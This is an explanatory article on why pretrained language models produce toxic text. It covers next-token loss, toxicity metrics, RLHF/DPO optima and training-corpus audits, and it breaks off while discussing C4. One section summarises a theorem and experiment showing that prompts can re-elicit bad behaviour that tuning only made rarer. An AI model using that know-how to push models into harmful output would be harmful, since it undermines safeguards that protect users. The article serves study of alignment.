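# Toxic and harmful text from language models trained only to predict the next token

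## Base models, toxic text and preference tuning

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It generates text by repeating this step. Developers first train the model on very large amounts of text, mostly from the web. A model with only this training can produce insults, slurs and harmful advice, sometimes after an opening that gives no hint of them. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) named this "toxic degeneration" in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* and built a test for it that many researchers have since adopted. In January 2022, OpenAI made models further trained on human judgements the default for its customers, and claimed less toxic text as one of the benefits.

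### Tokens, pretraining and sampling

The pieces of text are called tokens. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes them as chunks that an algorithm selects by how often they occur. In Barolo's account, most are whole words, perhaps a third are fragments that the model combines into rarer words, and the vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model receives the start of a passage and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For example, if the next word after "the kettle began to" is "boil", and the model gave "boil" a probability of 0.3, the adjustment raises that probability and lowers those of the other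 tokens. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The next-token objective is to give the highest possible probability to whatever token comes next in the training text, whether the text comes from an encyclopedia or a quarrel.

The training text comes largely from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages. Few developers publish exactly what they used, but the institute AI2 did so for Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens that it assembled. According to Barolo, 85.3% of Dolma came from Common Crawl, and much of the rest was code, books, scientific papers and encyclopedias.

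Generating text from a model involves sampling, in which a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process with the longer passage. Users often restrict which tokens can be drawn. Gehman and colleagues, for example, used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, and they stopped each continuation at 20 tokens. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different continuation each time, and a continuation with a one-in-a-hundred chance will eventually appear if the prompt is run enough times. So whether a model "produces toxic text" is nearly always a question of how often it does so, and in how many tries.

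### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, with no training to follow instructions. Some researchers call it instruction-naive or pretrained-only. When a user types a question, the model continues the text as if the question were the beginning of a document.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give a harmless example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They showed GPT-3, an OpenAI base model with 175 billion parameters, a few lines of code and asked what the list named C was for. GPT-3 listed four possible answers, lettered A to D, without choosing one. They chose the prompt to illustrate this behaviour but did not hand-pick the output, and they add that GPT-3 does answer this question about half the time. Both results are plausible continuations, because some web pages that ask a question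 about code go on to answer it and others are quizzes. Given other prompts in the paper, GPT-3 produced more prompts of the same kind or a page of invented questions and answers. If a prompt looks like the first post of a forum thread, a likely continuation is replies from other posters, in the tone typical of such threads.

Larger models still do this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a continuation by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-3. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model gives the right name, then continues with unrelated dated entries like those that surround articles on web pages.

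A base model produces an insult in the same way as it produces the exam options. Some of the documents that could begin with this prompt contain abusive language, and the model has sampled one of them.

### Toxic text and harmful output

Toxic text is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gives this definition in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. Harmful output is a wider class that covers any text that can cause damage, including dangerous advice that is politely worded.

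Toxic text and harmful text overlap, but either can occur without the other. If a model asked for a joke about a stubbed toe produces a line with three swearwords in it, some readers will find it rude and a toxicity classifier will probably score it high, but it harms nobody. A model could also write, in warm and grammatical prose, that a reader with diabetes can stop taking insulin once he feels well again. That wording wouldn't drive anyone out of a discussion, but a reader who followed the advice could die.

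Harm is also much harder to measure. Ouyang and colleagues wanted their models to be harmless, meaning that they should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. They first had paid labelers mark each output as potentially harmful or not, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They give the example of a toxic output that does damage in a public chatbot but is useful to an engineer who needs examples for training a toxicity detector. They instead asked narrower questions that labelers could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class, contains sexual or violent content, or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

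Toxicity is usually measured without such guesswork, by a program that scores the words in a text. The program can score millions of texts, which is largely why so much of the evidence about base models concerns toxicity and so little concerns the insulin case. A low toxicity score is weak evidence that a model's advice is safe.

### The Perspective API and its score

The program is usually the Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. (An API is a service that other programs call over a network, in this case by sending a short text and receiving scores.) Jigsaw built it for comment sections, where publishers such as the *New York Times* used it to help moderators. It gives separate scores for toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and a few other attributes, but researchers mostly use only the toxicity score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau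 and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training text.

Perspective API uses a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a version trained on 38 million records, mostly in English, drawn from comments that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The classifier gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a GitHub user, describes this score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as having the attribute being scored, so a toxicity score is an estimate of how likely readers are to call a text toxic.

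The score therefore does not measure severity. A mild insult that everybody recognises as one can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers miss. The classifier's only input is the text, so the score also does not take into account who is speaking to whom.

Researchers disagree about how literally to take the toxicity score as a probability. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a meaningful probability because Jigsaw calibrates it, adjusting the raw outputs to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalises the scores against a collection in which half the comments are toxic, a far higher proportion than in any ordinary body of text, so a score of 0.8 doesn't match any frequency found in practice. They also point out that annotators could mark a comment as toxic for rudeness alone, whereas the published definition also requires that the comment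 be likely to make people leave the discussion. These objections seem right, especially when a single score is read as a fact about how readers would respond. They matter less when two models are compared on the same prompts with the same version of the classifier, though its systematic errors, such as high scores for harmless sentences that mention a minority identity, can still distort the result. The usual cutoff of 0.5 is best treated as a convention.

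According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, researchers can use the Perspective API until December 31, 2026, when the service closes.

### Two measures of a model's toxicity

Perspective scores individual texts. To measure a whole model, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and used the first halves as prompts. They had each model write 25 continuations of every prompt, scored them all with Perspective, and reported two numbers for each model.

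Expected maximum toxicity is the average, over prompts, of the highest toxicity score among the continuations of each prompt. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. Both are easier to see on a toy set of two prompts with five continuations each:

| | Toxicity scores of the five continuations | Highest | Any at 0.5 or more? |
|---|---|---|---|
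| Prompt A | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.62 | 0.62 | yes |
| Prompt B | 0.03, 0.07, 0.12, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.30 | no |

The expected maximum toxicity is (0.62 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.46. One of the two prompts has a continuation that scores at or above 0.5, so the toxicity probability is 1/2 = 0.5.

Both measures depend on the worst continuation of each prompt, so they don't describe a typical one. The plain average of the ten scores is about 0.17, and only one continuation in ten reaches the threshold. Focusing on the worst continuation is reasonable if the worry is that a single bad reply does the damage, but the figures will seem more alarming than they are to readers who mistake them for the rate of toxic continuations. The two measures also respond differently to scores near the threshold. If the worst continuation of prompt B had scored 0.49 instead of 0.30, the expected maximum toxicity would rise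 to about 0.56 and the toxicity probability would not change. At 0.51, the toxicity probability would jump to 1.

The toxicity probability depends heavily on the number of continuations sampled per prompt, which is usually 25. Suppose each continuation has the same chance q of scoring 0.5 or more, whatever the prompt. With k continuations, the toxicity probability is then 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 0.027, this gives about 0.13 when k is 5 and about 0.50 when k is 25. Real prompts differ widely in q, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows why a toxicity probability can't be interpreted without knowing the number of continuations.

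### From base model to assistant

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Its classic form is the procedure Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models.

They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers that people wrote or approved. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The training set held about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns to predict the next token at this stage, but in the new training text a helpful answer follows a question, rather than four exam options.

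Writing model answers is slow, and people can often tell which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good one. So the contractors next ranked answers that the models had produced, between four and nine for each prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. Every ranking breaks up into pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. On these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for how much people would prefer that answer. If r is the reward model's output, x the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, training makes this quantity small on average:

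−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the chance that a labeler prefers it is 73%. If its reward is 2 higher, the chance is 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise the score. Left to itself this tends to go wrong, because the reward model is only an approximation to what people prefer and hard optimisation finds its mistakes. OpenAI therefore subtracted a KL penalty, a cost for moving the tuned model's output probabilities away from those of the model it started from. What the algorithm raises is, in essence,

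r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the tuned model gives to answer y, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the SFT model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that tuning has made a hundred times more probable costs about 4.6β, so it has to earn at least that much extra reward. For the InstructGPT models OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary next-token training on pretraining text, to keep performance on standard language tests from dropping. The old objective never quite leaves the process.

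Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result in fewer steps. It uses the same kind of pairs but no separate reward model, and the model need not generate new answers during training. DPO replaces the reward r(x, y) in the reward model's formula with β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ). It then trains the language model itself to raise the probability of preferred answers, relative to the starting model, more than that of rejected ones. The goal of staying close to the starting model is therefore built into the formula.

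Preference tuning covers RLHF, DPO and similar methods, which train a model towards answers that people prefer. According to Lambert, SFT trains a model token by token towards one given answer, while preference tuning judges whole responses and includes negative feedback about which answers to avoid. This negative feedback is relevant to toxicity because a set of good examples contains no bad ones to steer away from. Alongside preference tuning, post-training now also rewards models for answers that a program can check, such as in mathematics or coding.

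There are two reasons not to expect too much of preference tuning. First, it discourages toxic text only to the extent that the people comparing outputs mark such text down, and during training Ouyang and colleagues had their labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of harmlessness when the two conflicted. Second, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, and suggests that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, tuning might also leave the model's faults in place and only make them less likely to surface.

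Explanations of the toxicity differ. Ouyang and colleagues point to the training objective, which they call misaligned because predicting web pages is a different goal from following instructions helpfully and safely. Gehman and colleagues put more emphasis on the training text and urge developers to choose it more carefully. Cleaner text would reduce toxicity a great deal if the second view is right, but less if the first is. How much of the toxicity comes from each source, and how much does tuning remove?

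## What the next-token objective rewards, in theory

A short calculation settles part of the disagreement between these two explanations. Pretraining minimises a known formula, so we can work out which model would minimise it perfectly and what that model would do with toxic text.

### The loss and its minimum

Let c stand for a context, meaning all the text up to some point in a document, and t for the token that comes next. Write p(t | c) for how often t follows c in text of the kind the developers collected, and q(t | c) for the probability that the model gives it. The loss on a single token is −log q(t | c). It is zero if the model gave probability 1 to the token that actually came next, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The average over everything that can follow c is the cross-entropy:

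L(c) = −Σ p(t | c) log q(t | c)

where the sum runs over all tokens t. The pretraining loss is the average of L(c) over contexts, with common contexts counting for more.

Adding and subtracting log p(t | c) inside the sum splits the cross-entropy in two:

L(c) = −Σ p(t | c) log p(t | c) + Σ p(t | c) log( p(t | c) / q(t | c) )

The first sum is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even when the true frequencies are known. It doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the text to the model, which is the extra loss from using q in place of p. It is never negative, because log u ≤ u − 1 implies that −KL ≤ Σ (q − p) = 0, and it is zero only if q = p for every token. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the text.

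Suppose that after some context the next word is an insult in 10% of cases and something polite in the other 90%. With natural logarithms, the loss for different models is:

| Probability the model gives the insult | Loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | 0.325 | infinite |
| 2% | 0.409 | 0.325 | 0.084 |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |

A model that produces toxic text more or less often than it appears in the training data has a higher loss than one that matches the data. If 10% of the training text is toxic, pretraining would lower a more toxic model's rate, but only to 10%.

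Researchers who study how loss falls with scale use the same split. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits a constant to the part of the loss that bigger models don't remove and interprets it as an estimate of the entropy. The part that shrinks approximates the KL divergence. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the split as an exact identity and concludes that adding parameters and data does not change the entropy. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model reaches the minimum loss only with unlimited data and enough capacity. Scaling up therefore brings a model closer, on average, to its training text, but the loss does not reward it for being less toxic than that text.

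### How a prompt changes the toxic share

A model that minimizes the next-token loss matches the conditional probabilities in its training distribution, so the toxicity of its output depends on the prompt. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect.

Take an invented corpus in which 2% of contexts are toxic, in the sense that they come from places where abuse is normal. A user supplies a prompt that is 20 times likelier to occur in a toxic context than in any other. The share of toxic contexts among those that contain the prompt is

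(0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98 × 1) = 0.40 / 1.38 ≈ 29%

The prompt need not contain a single rude word. It could be a phrase that people mostly type when they are about to start an argument. Other prompts move the share by other amounts:

| Frequency of the prompt in toxic contexts, relative to other contexts | Toxic share given the prompt |
|---|---|
| one fifth | 0.4% |
| equal | 2% |
| 20 times | 29% |
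| 400 times | 89% |

Suppose also that half of all continuations in toxic contexts are toxic, and one in 200 elsewhere. A prompt that is equally common in both then has about a 1.5% chance of a toxic continuation, and the prompt that is 20 times as common in toxic contexts has about a 15% chance. Even 1.5% is enough to show up in the usual tests, because the toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, would be about 31%. Even an ideal predictor would therefore sometimes produce toxic text after innocuous prompts.

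The effect also compounds during generation because each sampled token becomes part of the context. If a mildly hostile sentence appears by chance, the next sentence is more likely to be toxic.

### The claim that the objective is misaligned

Ouyang and colleagues put their case against the next-token objective in two sentences. Written out in full, with the steps they leave implicit, it runs as follows:

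1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token on a web page.
2. The people who deploy the model want something else, which Ouyang and colleagues phrase as "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely".
3. A trained model tends to do what its training rewarded.
4. For some prompts, the likely continuation on a web page is unhelpful or unsafe.
5. So for those prompts the model will tend to write unhelpful or unsafe text, and the objective is misaligned.

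An aligned model here means one that acts as its users intend, including intentions they leave unspoken, such as that the answer shouldn't be abusive. Misalignment in this sense is a mismatch between an objective and a use. For example, the next-token objective would suit a linguist who wanted an accurate statistical picture of how people write online.

Nobody seriously disputes what pretraining rewards or that deployers want something different. But the same behaviour can satisfy two different objectives, so the argument also depends on two other premises, that models do what training rewarded and that likely continuations are unsafe. The loss calculation supports the first, at least for an ideal model, but whether the second holds depends on the text.

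One reply, based on that dependence, is that the fault lies in the text and not in the loss. The loss is lowest when q = p, whatever p is. If the training text contained no insults, the ideal model would write none, and if every question in it had a careful answer, the ideal model would answer carefully. Ouyang and colleagues' own supervised fine-tuning supports this reply. It keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text, and labelers preferred the resulting model's output to GPT-3's even without reinforcement learning.

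The reply goes too far in treating the loss as neutral, however. Developers want a model to know about things that it should not do. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A useful model should be aware of the misconception, but it certainly shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. In the same way, a model that helps moderate a forum has to recognise insults. In plain next-token training every passage is something to imitate, and the loss has no separate setting for text that the model should understand but not write. (Some researchers try to supply one by labelling the training text as good or bad.)

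The loss also weights errors by how often they occur, regardless of the harm they do. Suppose a developer cleans the text so thoroughly that no insult ever follows a certain context. A model that still gives insults 1% of the probability there has an extra loss of only −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Leaving out something that the text does contain can add far more loss, as the infinite entry in the first table shows. Cleaning the text therefore removes the reward for writing insults but adds only a very weak penalty.

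One can also dispute the idea that models do what training rewarded. The loss is an average over the training text, so it doesn't reward any particular continuation of a prompt that never occurs there. If the prompt had occurred, the loss would have rewarded whatever text came next, and one can imagine different continuations.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make this precise and test it on a tiny artificial language in which every sentence is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's. They trained a transformer, the kind of network that underlies most current language models, until it predicted this language as well as possible. They then gave it prompts that break the rules, such as "abaa", where an a follows a b. No correct sentence starts that way, but a model can still complete the prompt so that it has equal numbers of each letter. The transformer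 did so 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. They also trained two models with an extra term in the loss, designed to encourage balancing the letters in one and discourage it in the other. All three models reached the same minimal loss on the test text, but the two additional models balanced the letters at very different rates. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive biases, which are tendencies that come from the design of the network and the training procedure.

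Few prompts in a natural language have a probability of exactly zero, but very rare ones raise nearly the same problem. If a type of prompt makes up one millionth of the text, a KL divergence of 5 on those prompts, which is a large error, raises the model's average loss by only 0.000005.

How much this reply weakens the case against the objective depends on the prompts. It matters little for tests like Gehman and colleagues', who took their prompts from web pages, and more for the long, unusual instructions that people give to assistants. Even for those instructions, it shouldn't reassure developers, because if training never rewarded toxic text after a given prompt, it never discouraged it either. The reply shows that the objective leaves much of a model's behaviour undetermined, which is more a reason to test models than a defence of the objective.

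The third reply is that a base model may have no settled character that could be aligned or misaligned. Web text has millions of authors, and to predict the next word well a model has to pick up clues about who is writing. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model trained this way can infer properties of the likely author from the context, including beliefs and goals, and that these inferences shape what it writes next. He surveys evidence for this, but describes the models of the time as error-prone and claims only that they model communication in a narrow sense. If he is right, a base model can imitate a patient teacher or an angry forum poster, depending on the prompt. The Bayes calculation is a crude version of this view with only two kinds of author.

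Two members of Ouyang's team each spent an hour looking for text to place before a user's instruction so that GPT-3 would treat it as an instruction, and the team kept the prefix whose outputs the reward model scored highest. Labelers preferred GPT-3's output with such a prefix to its output without one, so the base model could already produce some of the helpful behaviour.

Of the three replies, this one seems the most illuminating because it explains why the same model can be courteous in one test and vile in the next. The practical problem remains, though. A user's question doesn't specify what kind of author should answer it, so the model falls back on the mixture of authors in its training text, which nobody assembled with the user's interests in mind. It is fair to call the decision to deploy a pure predictor as an assistant "misaligned", but the word is too strong for the loss alone,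 because the same loss gives good or bad results depending on the text and the prompt.

### The optimum of preference tuning

Preference tuning changes what the model is rewarded for. In RLHF the quantity to maximise is the reward minus the KL penalty, averaged over the answers y that the tuned model π writes to a prompt x:

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

As with the pretraining loss, the ideal solution has an exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation in an appendix. It starts from a candidate solution:

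π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z

Put this in place of r in the quantity to maximise. The terms in π₀ cancel, and the average becomes

β log Z − β × KL divergence from π to π\*

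The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible tuned model is π\*. Its probability for each answer is proportional to the starting probability times exp(r/β).

Now suppose that before tuning 10% of the continuations of some prompt are toxic. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all the toxic ones have the same reward and all the others a reward that is higher by 2. With β = 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds of a toxic continuation by exp(−2/0.5) = exp(−4), or about 1/55. The odds fall from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 490, which is a probability of 0.2%. Other values of β give quite different results:

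| | Probability that a continuation is toxic | Chance of at least one in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 10% | 93% |
| β = 1 | 1.5% | 31% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 5% |
| β = 0.2 | 0.0005% | 0.01% |

At β = 0.5 the tuned model is fifty times less likely to write something toxic, but a million replies to such prompts would still include about 2,000 toxic ones. For any positive β and finite reward, exp(r/β) is positive, so tuning can't reduce the probability of a toxic answer to zero if the model could give that answer before.

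Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as another use of Bayes' rule. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the tuned model is the posterior. On this reading, tuning and prompting both change the same odds. If a prompt makes toxic text 20 times more likely relative to other text in the starting model, it does the same in the ideal tuned model, as long as the reward gap stays at 2. The 0.2% in the example would then become 3.9%.

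The penalty preserves a little of the toxicity, but dropping it would make the model's text less varied. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, or shares it among several if they tie. Assuming the reward model scores insults low, such a model would never write one, but unless there were a tie, it would give the same reply every time. Korbak and colleagues don't want this even from a perfect reward, because a language model is supposed to produce varied text.

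Rewards are also imperfect. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compare tuning on an ideal reward with tuning on an imperfect one. They find that the shortfall from using the imperfect reward grows with the size of the reward model's errors and with 1/β. A developer who lowers β to remove the last toxic replies therefore relies more on the reward model as the tuned model moves away from the text it started with. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, averaging several reward models reduces the problem.

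Korbak and colleagues describe a rule that makes the probability of text containing a curse exactly zero. It multiplies the starting probability of any such text by 0 and of all other text by 1, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The simplest way to apply the rule is to discard each unacceptable sample and draw again. This works for a list of banned words. For toxicity in general, it is only as good as the classifier that decides what to discard, and a word list does not help with polite but dangerous advice.

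Real tuning only approximates the formula. For InstructGPT, the starting model π₀ is the SFT model, so the 10% starting probability would have to be the SFT model's, not GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in pretraining text, which moves the optimum somewhat back towards the distribution of web text.

Tuning algorithms also stop short of the optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the best achievable gain in average reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the starting and the tuned model. In the example, the average reward rises by 0.196, which is 0.5 times a sum of 0.392. They used this result to measure how close real methods come to the limit on one safety task and one summarisation task. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, and a later one called GRPO both fell well short. The method that came close draws many answers and keeps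 the one with the highest reward, which takes many times the computation for every reply. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping the training early. The 0.2% therefore describes an ideal procedure, and the real figure after tuning could be well above it.

### What Wolf and colleagues prove from the remaining probability

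Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, if tuning leaves a small chance of toxic text, some prompt will always make that chance large again.

The argument assumes that the model's distribution over text is a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one whose weight α is greater than zero. Every sentence has a true score from −1 to +1 for the behaviour in question, and the ill-behaved component must have a clearly negative average score whatever text comes before. The two components must also remain distinguishable. However long a text the ill-behaved component has produced, its predictions for the next sentence must still differ from the other component's by at least a fixed KL divergence, on average.

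Under these assumptions, there is a prompt after which the whole model behaves almost as badly as its ill-behaved component, because the prompt shifts the weights of the components through the Bayesian updating already described. The sufficient prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds a fixed amount to the length, and making it a million times rarer adds twice that amount. Wolf and colleagues extend the result to models with a fixed protective instruction and to systems that draw several answers and return the best-behaved one. Both measures make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. More encouragingly, they suggest that capping prompt length might in theory protect a model that is well aligned to begin with.

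The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but the theorem also requires the bad text to form a component that stays bad and recognisable over long stretches. The optimum of preference tuning guarantees that toxic continuations keep some probability, but not that they form such a component. A model that occasionally produces a stray insult and then returns to normal would not meet the conditions. Wolf and colleagues' abstract refers to any behaviour with a finite probability, which is easy to read as a broader claim than the theorem supports, although the abstract includes the qualifier "within the limits of this framework".

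They also looked for the effect in a real model, Meta's Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the true components from a network, so they used a copy fine-tuned towards bad behaviour as a stand-in. The chat model's behaviour deteriorated roughly as the theory predicts. They tested agreeableness and hostility to immigration, so the experiment gives only indirect support for toxicity. In a pretrained model, which they found easy to push into bad behaviour, good and bad behaviour seemed about five times less distinguishable than in the chat model. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and in their theory greater distinctness shortens the prompt needed to elicit it.

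The theorem is about the worst prompt that exists. It has little bearing on normal use because it gives no estimate of how often users would come across such a prompt. It also assumes that the model works alone, whereas a company can put a separate filter between the model and the user.

### What the mathematics leaves open

All of these results describe ideal models or worst cases. For real models, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the avoidable part of the loss into an error from limited data and an error from limited parameters. It is not known whether either error raises or lowers toxicity, so a real model could be more or less toxic than its training text.

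Cagnetta and colleagues show that a model can learn a relation between two words far apart only if the relation stands out from the random noise in the training text. The distance over which the model can use context therefore grows with the amount of text. Their predictions matched the behaviour of small models they trained on short stories and Wikipedia articles. Presumably a model trained on too little text will also miss distant clues about tone, such as an opening line showing that the insults to come are dialogue in a play.

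A model can predict poorly in toxic contexts with little effect on its average loss. If those contexts make up 2% of the text, a KL divergence of 0.5 confined to them adds only 0.01 to the average. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore continue toxic text very differently.

Sampling settings also affect how often a model produces toxic text, though they are not part of the objective. In the example where an insult has a 10% probability and a single polite word has 90%, nucleus sampling at 90% would remove the insult and keep only the polite word. Another common setting, the temperature T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales. At T = 0.5, the insult falls from 10% to about 1.2%. But if the context is already hostile and the insult has a 60% probability, the same temperature raises it to about 69%. Conservative sampling makes the most likely kind of text even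 more likely, whether it is polite or abusive, so a toxicity figure is hard to interpret without the settings used to produce it.

For preference tuning, the theory differs most from practice in how it treats the reward. The derivation takes r(x, y) as given for every prompt and every answer, but a reward model learns from comparisons on a limited set of prompts. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the tuned model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. If labelers never compared two answers about insulin, the score for a dangerous one depends on how the reward model generalises from other topics. The safe answer might score 2 points higher, or the same, or even lower because the dangerous answer is warmer in tone. If the scores are equal, the formula leaves the dangerous answer exactly as likely, relative to the safe one, as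 it was before tuning.

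## How much toxic text the training data contains

If an ideal model reproduces the frequencies in its training text, the amount of toxic text in the corpus largely determines how toxic the model will be. Researchers have estimated this amount for several corpora, usually by running a classifier over the text and counting the passages that score above a cutoff. Their main estimates range from 0.2% to 9.1%, but much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

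### GPT-2's training text

Gehman and colleagues audited two corpora, WebText and OpenWebText, of about 8 million documents each. OpenAI trained GPT-2, its 2019 model, on WebText, and OpenWebText is a public imitation of that corpus. Both consist of web pages linked from the forum site Reddit. OpenWebText includes only pages linked in posts with a popularity score of at least 3.

The Perspective API gave a toxicity score of 0.5 or above to 2.1% of documents in OpenWebText and 4.3% in WebText, or roughly 170,000 and 340,000 documents. To check the classifier, three of the researchers judged 100 OpenWebText documents themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time.

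The higher figure is surprising because OpenAI had used a blocklist to exclude links from sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits (Reddit communities). The audit shows that a good deal of toxic text remained, but not how much the blocklist removed, because nobody has published a score for WebText without it. Comparing the two corpora doesn't answer this either, since they cover different periods and have only about 29% of their documents in common. Some of the toxic text may have remained because a blocklist of subreddits doesn't exclude abusive pages that people share in ordinary communities.

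OpenWebText includes its documents' web addresses, so Gehman and colleagues could trace their sources. They matched news sites to published ratings of factual reliability and found that less reliable sites had a larger share of toxic documents (a rank correlation of −0.35). At least 212,000 documents, or 3%, came from links shared on subreddits that Reddit had either banned or quarantined (restricted access to). These documents were considerably more toxic than the rest.

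WebText, GPT-2's training text, does not include web addresses, so sources are known only for the roughly 2.3 million documents that also appear in OpenWebText. At least 272,000 of these came from news sites of low or mixed reliability, and at least 63,000 had been shared on banned or quarantined subreddits. WebText included at least 40,000 pages shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned. The subreddit counts reflect who shared a page rather than who wrote it, and some of the pages were presumably ordinary news articles.

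Books can be more toxic than web pages by this measure. Gehman and colleagues scored 100,000 random sentences from BooksCorpus, the 7,000 books OpenAI used to train GPT-1, and 9.1% counted as toxic. In one example they print, a character in a novel shouts abuse at another.

### Common Crawl and C4

Reddit users had in effect preselected GPT-2's training text. Later models learned mostly from Common Crawl, which has no such selection. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) took a random 1% of the files from Common Crawl's late 2020 crawl, a total of 5.8 million pages, and searched them for hate speech in three ways. HateSonar, a fairly simple classifier, flagged 4.02% of the pages. DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.24%. A search for pages with at least three phrases from a list of hateful terms flagged 6.38%.

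The three methods gave similar totals but flagged different kinds of pages. The phrase list caught racial slurs, while HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and racial conspiracy theories. Many of the pages that DELIMIT flagged were pornographic and mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. Each method caught clear hate speech that the others missed, so the true share could be higher than any of the three figures, although all three presumably also flag some harmless pages.

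Luccioni and Viviano then tested a popular way of selecting good pages. A language model trained on high-quality text such as Wikipedia measures how predictable each page is, and developers keep the most predictable ones. This worked well against sexual content. Three or more sexual terms appeared in 0.42% of the most predictable third of pages, compared with 3.11% of the least predictable third. The method did little against hate speech, which can be fluent and well punctuated. HateSonar flagged somewhat fewer pages in the most predictable third than in the least predictable (3.47% against 5.09%), but DELIMIT flagged slightly more (5.77% against 5.66%).

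A cruder method is to discard pages that contain banned words. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), on which Google trained its T5 models, comes from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Its makers removed every page that contained any word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

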